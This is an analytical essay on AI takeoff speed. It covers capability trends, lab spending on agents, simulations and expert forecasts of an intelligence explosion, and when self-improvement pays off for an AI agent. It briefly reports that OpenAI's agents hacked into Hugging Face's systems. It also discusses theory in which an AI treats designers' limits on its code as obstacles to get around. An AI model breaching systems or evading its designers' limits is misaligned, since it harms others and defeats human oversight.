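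METR's time horizons look more dramatic. Anthropic says the length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, which doesn't show growth speeding up. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but the steep curve is compatible with a growth rate that has stopped rising.

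METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. The test therefore can't distinguish between, for example, a true horizon of 20 hours, which would be roughly in line with the earlier trend, and one of 100 hours, which would mean that progress had become much faster. It reached this limit just as AI began to do a large part of the research.

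In September Anthropic described AI as growing "exponentially more powerful" and starting to take over more of its own development (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Both statements may be true, but neither means that progress is accelerating in the way an intelligence explosion requires. The growth rate would have to rise, and in exponential growth it is constant.

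### More chips at the same time

If models do improve much faster in 2027, the cause could be AI's help with research or growth in spending, and the two would be hard to separate. Hyperdimensional's essay anticipated this difficulty. It pointed out that laboratories would bring far larger data centres online at about the same time as they began to use automated researchers, and it predicted faster progress in 2026 than in any earlier year, partly for that reason.

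The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI has risen since the company began tracking it in January 2025, and it reached a record in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the increase coincided with greater use of Codex and more available compute. Researchers can set up more experiments with better agents and run more of them with more chips, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from each.

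The compute used by the agents themselves has grown even faster. OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure doesn't show how large the share has become. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent, but if it started at 0.01 per cent, it was still only 1 per cent after the increase.

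In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents consumed a little over $600 worth a day at the prices the company charges customers. By October the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to OpenAI. The company's own costs are presumably lower, but $2,400 is twice what eight hours of human work would cost at the $150 an hour that METR used for its speedrun comparison. When Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback, they treated inference as a small share of research spending, which may not stay reasonable for long.

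Agents' working time has grown in the same way. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of continuous running, for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents had still worked less than the people. An agent-workday doesn't necessarily produce the same results as a person's workday. If it did, the organisation would have had about four times as much labour in mid-August as its people alone supplied. OpenAI warns that the pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

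Spending and feedback are hard to separate even in principle, because a better model can lead a company to spend more on agents. Separating them requires knowing how much the company would have gained from the better model on the same budget.

### The pace is partly a choice

Capability curves also depend on companies' decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning and strengthened its security, testing and monitoring. Irtafax reports that monitoring can use about 20 per cent as much inference compute as the work it checks, so a laboratory that spends $10 million on agents may need another $2 million to monitor them.

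Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, because the company hired new people and existing researchers moved from other areas. The growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident. Some of that work may make models more useful, but if a company moves people and agents to safety, its models may improve more slowly even as AI gets better at research.

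Restraint might spread beyond one company. In September Amodei called for government regulation and a broader industry slowdown. Anthropic has written that it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. Local opposition also affects the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

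A flat capability curve in late 2026 or 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that the feedback is weak. If capabilities rose suddenly after a pause, that would also be poor evidence of strong feedback, because the company may be releasing several months of held-back improvements at once. Interpreting either pattern would require knowing when the company paused and which work continued.

### What companies could publish

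Cunningham and colleagues name three main gaps in the public data: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the labs, how the labs divide their research budgets among people, experiments, inference and data, and how much models contribute directly to research, for instance their share of technical advances. With these figures, outsiders could subtract the effects of spending step by step.

The best ECI score might rise by 20 points in a year instead of 14. If companies disclosed that training compute had grown tenfold that year instead of fourfold, the extra compute would account for all six additional points. If it had grown only fourfold, as before, algorithms must have improved by a further factor of about 2.5. Researchers would then need to check whether the laboratories had hired more people or bought more chips for experiments. Only an improvement that these changes couldn't explain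 would suggest that better AI had made the research more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for separate figures for researchers and engineers, by seniority, because total headcount mixes them with other staff. They also want spending on experiments and inference broken down by field and over time. Total research spending would help too, but only with a suitable price index, because the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not. A laboratory that doubles its spending while the price of compute halves increases its research by much more than one that spends the additional money on higher pay.

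They also ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run, which would show how far progress still depends on larger runs.

AI companies have begun to publish some of this data. OpenAI's November report gives agent spending per researcher, success rates by type of task, and staff accounts of who thought of the main ideas, which come close to measuring AI's share of technical advances. OpenAI also argues that governments should require laboratories to report such indicators. Whitfill and Cunningham welcome the data that companies released in 2026 but think the companies could publish much more. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

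## Simulations and expert forecasts of the speed of takeoff

No company has handed all of its AI research to AI, so forecasters cannot measure how fast progress would be if one did. They estimate it by simulating the feedback between AI and AI research or by asking experts for probabilities. Both methods rely on guesses where data are missing, so much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from differences in those guesses.

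### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's simulation, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, begins on the day a company fully automates its AI research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much thinking. It never gets more chips, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

Nobody knows how much faster software would then improve. Forethought cites a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct estimates implied a tenfold speed-up, but their separate estimates of each source of the gain implied 28-fold. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold, with faster thinking contributing a factor of 5.5 and extra copies of the AI only 2.8, because parallel workers duplicate effort. Forethought chose a more cautious range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would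 already have made the easiest improvements.

The simulation runs many times, each time drawing its inputs at random from such ranges. In 57 per cent of runs the company makes at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18 per cent it makes at least ten. Forethought rounds these to 60 and 20 per cent and warns against taking more than one digit seriously. A year of progress means the progress made in a year at the recent pace. Forethought attributes half of that pace to growth in compute, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one.

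If software kept improving at the pace it reached on the first day, without feedback, the chance of three years of progress in one year would still be about 60 per cent. This is because the initial jump is above six in about 60 per cent of the draws from Forethought's range. Feedback speeds up some runs and slows others, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Feedback matters more for the extreme outcomes. If the pace held steady, about 21 per cent of runs would make three years of progress within four months, compared with 41 per cent in the simulation. The headline figure of 60 per cent is weak evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, because a single jump of the assumed size would also produce it.

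Forethought also tested two variations. Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changed the results. Starting from present-day AI and letting automation build up over five years raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32 per cent, presumably because that version assumes higher returns and leaves more room for improvement.

### Why Forethought's returns are above one

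Forethought's median for r, the returns to research, is 1.2, while Ho and Whitfill's central estimates all fall below one after they correct for fixed compute. Both start from similar measurements of progress in computer vision, 1.4 for Forethought and 1.26 for Ho and Whitfill. Forethought then makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
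| Better AI is smarter as well as more numerous (doubles r) | 2.8 |
| Progress also comes from work after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Most of the difference comes from how Forethought counts gains in intelligence. It converts the gain from more efficient training into the number of extra copies that would speed up research by the same amount. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this multiplies r by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Forethought settled on 2. Without this step, the other adjustments would leave r at about 0.6.

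Ho and Whitfill treat an AI's greater intelligence as adding nothing extra to research, which is hardly more rigorous than Forethought's factor of 2. But that factor is a guess based on thin evidence, and the conclusion depends on it.

Ho and Whitfill deduct two-thirds for compute, whereas Forethought's separate deductions for experiments and hardware together remove 58 per cent. Replacing both with the two-thirds deduction would lower Forethought's r to about 0.9, even with full credit for intelligence.

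In an appendix, Forethought argues that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even if only efficiency counts, and gives a range of 1 to 2. That range leaves out the last three deductions in the table, which would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6.

### How the ceiling ends the acceleration

Forethought assumes that, after full automation, training could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching a limit. It starts by comparing AI with the brain, which uses roughly 10^24 calculations for a lifetime of learning. An AI that needed 10^28 would be 10,000 times less efficient. Forethought widens this estimate to a range from a hundred to a million.

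It then lists seven ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person, such as studying far more data (a gain of 10 to 100,000 times) or spending more of its time on relevant material (3 to 10 times). The upper estimates multiply to about 10^14. Forethought cut this to 10^10 because the total seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. The largest measured gain it cites is only a hundredfold over three years, for training GPT-2.

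Because r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, a starting value of 1.2 drops below one a sixth of the way there. If the ceiling is eleven factors of ten away, the middle of Forethought's range, progress stops accelerating after a gain of less than a hundredfold. By then software is improving less than a third faster than on the first day of full automation, so nearly all the extra speed in this median case comes from the initial jump.

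Chan and colleagues' more dramatic result, a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half, includes no such decline because it assumes that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9. In the growth model with λ at 0.6, a tenfold acceleration takes about 12 doublings of efficiency if r is 1.9 and 33 if r is 1.2. Those 33 doublings, a gain of about ten orders of magnitude, would use up nearly all the room for improvement in Forethought's median case, and r would have to stay at 1.2 throughout.

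### Erdil and Barnett's objection

Forethought's simulation also assumes that thinking can always make up for a shortage of experimental compute, though less and less effectively (an elasticity of substitution of one). Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They cite an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argue that at that elasticity, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

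If thinking and compute start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.7 limits the speed-up to about fivefold, even if AI adds unlimited thinking. That is less than the sixfold pace needed for three years of progress in one. At 0.77, the limit is tenfold, which is what the five surveyed researchers expected when asked directly. No existing measurement can distinguish 0.7 from 0.77, since Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI laboratories ranged from about zero to 2.58.

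Erdil and Barnett concede that their evidence is of low quality and that the elasticity could be one or more. They also point out that experimental compute and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in other kinds of software. This suggests that progress needs compute, but it doesn't show how far extra thinking could replace compute.

They argue more broadly that AI will take over much of the ordinary economy before it can do all of a researcher's job. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judge that only six need abstract reasoning alone. But AI researchers do not handle tissue samples, so this example is weak evidence about AI laboratories.

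On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil rejected an intelligence explosion but still expected explosive economic growth. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so he has a commercial interest in that outcome. He and Barnett expected people to see the change coming because AI would disrupt one occupation after another. By contrast, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that if companies concentrate on automating their own research, progress could accelerate before most of the world knows about it.

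### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model in which the stock of chips keeps growing. Takeoff starts with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It ends with superintelligence, which the group defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at nearly every mental task.

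The strength of the feedback depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less because experiments have to wait for chips, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the median case of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), with better taste alone, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of runs, whereas Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 60 per cent.

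With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the 2025 version of the model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 per cent chance in under three years. Lifland's own forecasts were 30 and 60 per cent. He raised the second figure so much mainly because the model leaves out what AI might do for chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

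The group's latest update, from summer 2026, also simulates the training runs a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, set a six-month minimum for the first part of takeoff in a quarter of his simulations to allow for delays the model might still miss.

An earlier omission had a larger effect. The model that the group used in *AI 2027* to predict when coding would be fully automated had in effect assumed, without the group realising it, that software never gets harder to improve. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI would help research moved the predicted date back by about two years.

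The forecasts have since moved back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

His simplest method for dating it extrapolates AI's uplift to coding. He puts present uplift at 2, expects the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, uplift would reach 20 in about 21 months. If present uplift were only 1.2, it would take a year longer.

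Surveys at Anthropic gave 1.25 and, seven months later, 4, which would imply even faster growth than Kokotajlo assumes. But the first figure was a median for heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from comparing different groups and averages.

The group's dates are based on the assumption that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Pauses like those of 2026 would make the real dates later, even if the rest of the model were right.

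### Asking people directly

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. It asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

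The question covers growth from any source, so a huge purchase of chips could count, as could AI's help with research. But both groups thought a surge in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements after pretraining were the most likely to accelerate.

The deadline also makes the condition hard to meet, because the two-year period has to begin by the start of 2027. If 2027 brought only one year of progress at the old pace, 2028 would have to bring five. The experts' 20 per cent is therefore compatible with Forethought's 60 per cent, which assumes that full automation has already happened. For example, a one-in-three chance of full automation in time, multiplied by 60 per cent, gives 20 per cent.

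METR then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' median barely changed, moving to 20.5 per cent. The experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50 per cent only when they supposed that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. Even under that assumption, some superforecasters doubted that the acceleration would happen.

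The two groups differed far more about the consequences. The superforecasters' median probabilities for four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year, were all below 0.5 per cent, while the experts' were all above 18 per cent. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The groups were small and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so another sample could easily produce different medians.

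Individual forecasts can be just as unsettled. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* almost doubles its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15 per cent to a little under 30, and calls its guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". Combined with Forethought's 60 per cent chance that such automation would bring three years of progress in the following year, this implies a chance of roughly one in six that automation arrives by the end of 2028 and has that effect.

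### What judgement adds, and how well it has done

Experienced researchers are worth asking for forecasts because they may know which experiments could be smaller or which delays a model has missed, and nobody publishes data on either. But their forecasts are less independent than they look. Forethought used interviews from the research behind *AI 2027*, and Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt both reviewed Forethought's paper. Kokotajlo partly deferred to the same two reviewers in estimating a five-month doubling time. When these forecasts agree, it may be because they share assumptions.

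Forecasts can also depend more on a question's wording than on its subject. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model gave 2040 as the date for AGI. Compute and algorithmic efficiency then grew faster than he had expected, and with the newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

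In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported median forecasts of 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months, the horizon at that success rate would grow from one hour to eight in a year. The experts' date therefore implies a marked slowdown, unless the starting horizon is far below an hour. The panel's median year for AGI, if it arrives, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

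*AI 2027* depicted faster progress than has occurred, although the AI Futures Project estimates that reality has moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team set the scenario in a year it considered among the most likely, and that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by publication. The error is therefore smaller than if the scenario had been the group's central forecast.

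Anyone can check benchmark forecasts within a year or two. About half the questions in the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses were about benchmarks related to AI research. But a forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about takeoff, because the scores do not measure how much each gain speeds up the next.

When the group graded *AI 2027*, for example, AI's speed-up of software research was one of the measures furthest behind schedule, partly because the group now thinks it had overestimated that speed-up at the start of the scenario.

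## When improving itself serves an AI's goals better than acting

Forecasts of takeoff assume that companies want better AI and will pay for it. Kruel's other doubt was about an AI with its own goals, which has to divide its time and computing power between improving itself and pursuing those goals.

### The argument that almost any agent would improve itself

The standard argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is the drive to improve themselves. In the published version, Omohundro (2008) reasoned that changes to a system's own software or hardware can help it reach its goals over its entire future. The benefits can therefore be huge, so the system will be highly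 motivated to find such changes.

Omohundro did not think designers could easily prevent an AI from improving itself. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If its designers blocked access to its code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another program to run the improved calculations.

Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. Agents with very different final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the digits of pi, will often pursue the same intermediate goals. Better reasoning improves an agent's decisions whatever its goal, so Bostrom expected many kinds of agent to seek cognitive enhancement.

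Both writers added conditions that people often omit when repeating the argument. Omohundro expected an agent to remove its own irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Bostrom wrote that an agent might prefer less intelligence if acquiring more takes time and effort, or if using it requires extra storage and processing. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

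Kruel's objection can still apply under these conditions. Almost any agent has a reason to improve itself, but that reason is sufficient only if the agent gains more from improving itself than from using the same time and resources for something else.

### How long an agent needs to recover the time

Suppose that an agent has T days left and wants to produce as much as possible. It can spend c days making itself m times as productive, during which it produces nothing. If it acts at once, it produces T days' worth of output at its present rate. If it improves itself first, it produces m(T − c). It should therefore improve itself only if:

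m(T − c) > T, which is the same as T > mc/(m − 1)

If a 10 per cent gain takes 10 days, m is 1.1, and the agent needs more than 110 days left for improving first to increase its total output. With 200 days left, improving first gives it 209 days' worth of output instead of 200, but with 50 days left it gives only 44.

In general, it is worth spending up to one-eleventh of an agent's remaining time to get a 10 per cent gain. For an AI agent with eight hours to finish a task, that is about 44 minutes, which is perhaps long enough to write a useful script but far too short to train a new model.

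Further gains are usually harder to find. Suppose the agent has 1,000 days, the first 10 per cent gain takes 10 days, and each further 10 per cent gain takes twice as long as the one before.

| Improvements made | Days spent improving | Days left to act | Productivity | Total output, in days at the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 990 | 1.10 | 1,089 |
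| 2 | 30 | 970 | 1.21 | 1,174 |
| 3 | 70 | 930 | 1.33 | 1,238 |
| 4 | 150 | 850 | 1.46 | 1,244 |
| 5 | 310 | 690 | 1.61 | 1,111 |

The agent should improve itself four times and then stop, which produces about 24 per cent more than acting at once. A fifth improvement would take 160 of its remaining 850 days, or 19 per cent, and raise productivity by only 10 per cent. The fourth adds only about half a per cent to total output.

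This agent is right to choose self-improvement, but its productivity doesn't explode. With 10,000 days, it would make seven improvements and almost double its productivity. Even with a million days, or about 2,700 years, it would make only 14 and become 3.8 times as productive. Omohundro's argument explains why an agent would start improving itself, but how far it gets depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

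An AI that can run many copies of itself has a stronger reason to improve itself. If a thousand copies with 1,000 days each could divide the search perfectly and share every improvement without losing any time, they would be like one agent with a million days and would make 14 improvements instead of four. Research doesn't divide that neatly, but the comparison helps explain why a company that runs a model for millions of customers may gain from an improvement that wouldn't be worthwhile for a single agent working on one task.

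### When each gain shortens the next search

In the example, the agent's productivity gains did not help it find improvements faster. If each gain also speeds up its search by 10 per cent, the first four improvements take 10, 18, 33 and 60 days. The agent still stops after the fourth, because the doubling in difficulty far outweighs its extra speed, and its total output is 29 per cent higher than if it had acted immediately.

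The result is very different if difficulty rises more slowly. Suppose each search requires only 10 per cent more work than the last. The agent's greater speed exactly offsets this, so every improvement takes 10 days, and the agent should keep improving itself until 110 days remain. After 890 days and 89 improvements, it would be about 4,800 times as productive. In its last 110 days it would produce some 530 times as much as it could have by acting from the start. Someone who watched only its output would see nothing for the first 890 days, although its productivity would be growing at a steady percentage rate, as in the growth models when r equals one. An agent can therefore have good reason to spend most of its life on self-improvement without any self-sustaining acceleration.

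If each search requires just 5 per cent more work than the last, the searches get shorter, and an infinite series of them would take 220 days in total. This is an intelligence explosion, at least until the agent reaches some limit in its algorithms or hardware. An agent with 1,000 days should certainly take part, but an agent with 100 days left should not begin. Its first improvement would reduce its total output from 100 days' worth to 99, and continuing would reduce it further, because the agent would run out of time before the gains became large.

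### If the goal has no deadline

An agent with unlimited time can eventually make up the time it spends on any lasting improvement. It would accept every 10 per cent gain, even if each took twice as long as the last, but its progress would still slow down. After a million days it would have completed 16 improvements and become 4.6 times as productive.

If there is always another worthwhile improvement to make, an AI that makes every improvement before starting work will never start. An AI in this position would need some rule for dividing its resources between improving itself and pursuing its goal.

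*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) set out to test Omohundro's thesis mathematically in a similar setting. Its agent divides resources among several regions of a model universe and cares only about the final state, so an early result is worth no more than a late one. The paper defines a "cheap lunch" as a plan that uses some resources but causes no permanent loss and yields new ones. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make and later replace it.

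They prove that an agent can add such a plan in a region it does not care about without reducing the value of its main plan. The new resources have positive value if the agent's best strategy includes an action that requires them. But the proof covers only cheap lunches that use resources the main plan leaves idle. Kruel's problem arises when no resources are idle, so every hour of computing used for self-improvement is taken from the agent's work on its goal.

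### If the agent discounts the future

If the agent discounts future output, it again faces something like a deadline. Suppose it values each day's output at 0.1 per cent less than the previous day's. A search that delays all its later work by c days then reduces the value of that work by roughly 0.1c per cent, so a search for a 10 per cent gain is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 95 days. With search times of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 days, the agent would make four improvements and stop, as it did with a 1,000-day deadline. A 0.1 per cent chance each day of permanent shutdown has the same effect.

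Bostrom agrees that a very high discount rate strongly discourages investment, but points out that it does not rule out investments made in the distant future, because discounting shrinks the present value of the resources invested as well as the benefits. Discounting discourages investment because of the delay between the two, so an agent that discounts heavily can still have good reason to make an improvement that takes an hour.

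### If rivals compete

Competition can make self-improvement either less or more attractive. If a rival is about to seize the resources the agent needs, the agent may have only 100 days instead of 1,000, and it should act at once. But suppose two agents like the one in the table will meet on day 310, when the more productive one takes everything. An agent that stopped after four improvements would then lose to one that made a fifth, even though the fifth would reduce the output of an agent with no rival.

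In the extreme case Bostrom describes, an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence. It would place a very high value on enhancing itself, because it might gain enough of an advantage to shape the whole future. This may well be true, but it isn't evidence for a hard takeoff, since the agent could expect such an advantage only if self-improvement were fast enough to outpace its rivals.

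Omohundro thought rivals could also push an AI to improve itself by exploiting its inconsistent preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would keep travelling in circles and wasting its resources. Other agents could profit by offering it trades that it always accepts and always loses on. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for all such weaknesses in itself, including ones that nobody was yet exploiting.

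Bostrom thinks this gives agents no general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever exploiter, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. His view fits the inequality better, because correcting a harmless fault takes time without making the agent more productive.

### If the goal is easy to satisfy

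Some goals involve a fixed amount of work. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and can make one a day. Spending 10 days to become 10 per cent faster would delay the last paperclip from day 32 to about day 39. The break-even point is again 110 days, now measured as the time the job would take without the improvement.

Bostrom uses the same goal to argue the opposite. After making the paperclips, the agent could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but an agent that only maximised its chance of success would keep checking as long as doing so had no relevant downside and it had nothing better to do.

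Kruel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that anyone able to build such a powerful machine would probably also limit the time, space and energy it could use. Designers might forget to do this, but even a small penalty for using resources would eventually stop the checking, since each further check brings less benefit. A few goals conflict directly with self-improvement. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.

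### The value of computation

The inequality assumes that the agent knows how long an improvement will take and how much it will help. In practice it would have to estimate both, which also takes time. Computer scientists have long studied whether a program should think longer before it acts, which is a smaller version of this problem. In the 1960s, Good proposed using decision theory to answer that question.

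Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined the expected value of computation and applied it to a high-stakes medical problem. It is an estimate of how much further computation should improve a decision, minus the loss from delay. Suppose a program that chooses a treatment is right 80 per cent of the time, and an hour of further analysis would raise that to 85 per cent. If waiting an hour makes even the right treatment 10 per cent less beneficial, the expected benefit falls from 80 to 76.5 per cent of the maximum, so the program should recommend a treatment now.

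Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in their book *Do the Right Thing*. According to Liu's summary of one chapter of the book, *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), computation is not worthwhile when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when it cannot make a difference. A chess program with only one legal move should play it immediately, however powerful its computer.

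*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) addresses a question even closer to Kruel's. Metareasoning is reasoning about how to solve a problem, and any resources a program uses for it are no longer available for carrying out the solution. Horvitz and Breese therefore looked for the ideal split between the two. For the agent with T days, the rule would be to spend another day on improvement as long as it raises productivity by a larger percentage than the share of the remaining time it uses up. One day is 0.1 per cent of the remaining time when 1,000 days are left and 1 per cent when 100 are left.

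Self-improvement differs from ordinary deliberation mainly in how long the benefit lasts. Thinking harder about one chess move improves only that move, while a better method of analysis improves every later move. An agent therefore has good reason to invest more in its methods than in any single decision. The benefit is also less certain, because the search may find nothing. If the 10-day search for a 10 per cent gain has only a 50 per cent chance of success, the agent needs more than 210 days left, instead of 110, for the search to be worthwhile.

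An agent that considers improvements one at a time can also stop improving itself too early. Suppose it has 100 days left, and a 10-day improvement would raise its productivity by 10 per cent. On its own, this improvement would reduce total output from 100 days' worth to 99. But if it also cut the time needed for a further 50 per cent gain from 60 days to 20, making both improvements would raise total output to about 116. To notice this, the agent has to plan several improvements ahead, which can take a lot of computation.

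### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The logician Kurt Gödel's work on self-referential statements inspired the design and its name. The machine starts with two routines that share its computing time, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. It also holds a formal description of its hardware, code, environment and goal. The goal is typically to earn as much reward as possible over the rest of its life, taking into account the resources used by all its computation, including the proof search.

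The search routine looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that switching to it will yield a higher expected reward than continuing unchanged. Since an unchanged machine would keep searching, the comparison includes every alternative it might find later. A rewrite that brought a quick gain but prevented a much better change later would fail the test. The machine only needs to prove which option has the higher expected reward, without calculating the exact value of either. Schmidhuber suggests that this proof might be easy for a change that doubled the speed of part of the search routine, because making the change would take a negligible fraction of the machine's life.

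Some of his examples favour acting at once. In one, a machine with an empty fridge finds that the shops close in half an hour. It has no time to work out the best route, so it should make a small change to its plans, leave now, and decide the details later. In another, the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as quickly as possible. It may then delete most of its software, including the search for proofs, and so gain by becoming less intelligent.

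Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that spends 10 of them building faster hardware. By the inequality, this is worthwhile if the new hardware raises the machine's productivity by more than about 11 per cent, because the machine will have 90 years left to use it.

The Gödel machine only partly solves the problem of whether to improve itself or act. Its guarantee covers the decision to switch to new code but not the time spent searching for a proof. The programmers choose how the machine first divides its time between searching and acting, and it can change that division only after proving that a different one would be better. If its lifetime is short, it might never find a useful proof.

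The search could be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial method gives each possible proof-writing program a share of time that falls exponentially with the program's length. If the program that finds the right proof is 100 binary digits long, the search could take around 10^30 times as long as running that program directly. The machine must also ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, but most improvements to AI come without such proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the 2025 system that rewrites its own code, relies on test scores instead.

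### Better sensors, more hardware and outside help

Even an agent with plenty of time may have better uses for it than redesigning its own mind. Omohundro (2007) proposed in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improving systems will allocate all their physical and computational resources by one universal principle. A notice for one of his talks on the events site Upcoming calls this the "Resource Balance Principle" and applies it to when and how much a system works on improving its programs. In economic terms, the agent should spend its next hour on whatever adds most to its goal.

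Better sensors, which Kruel suggested, can easily be worth the time they take to build. If faulty measurements ruin half of an agent's experiments, a sensor that prevented this would double its useful output. The agent would therefore get more done by spending 50 days building one if it had more than 100 days left, compared with the 110 days needed to justify the 10-day productivity improvement. But as Bostrom points out, information has no instrumental value if it could never change a decision, so a better camera would not help an agent that proves theorems.

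Buying more hardware may be the best alternative to improving software. Suppose that the agent in the table can also buy chips, and that each 10 per cent gain from hardware takes 60 days, however much hardware it already has. It should make the first three software improvements, which take 10, 20 and 40 days, and then buy hardware five times instead of spending 80 days on the fourth. It ends up 2.1 times as productive and produces 35 per cent more than if it had acted at once. About a third of the gain in productivity comes from better software and the rest from chips.

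Hardware might also become easier to get as an agent expands. Bostrom imagines space probes that build copies of themselves from material they find. After the agent had built and launched one probe, gaining more resources would take it very little effort, so it might keep expanding even if each addition brought only a small benefit. Today's AIs can't do this because they have to get their chips from people.

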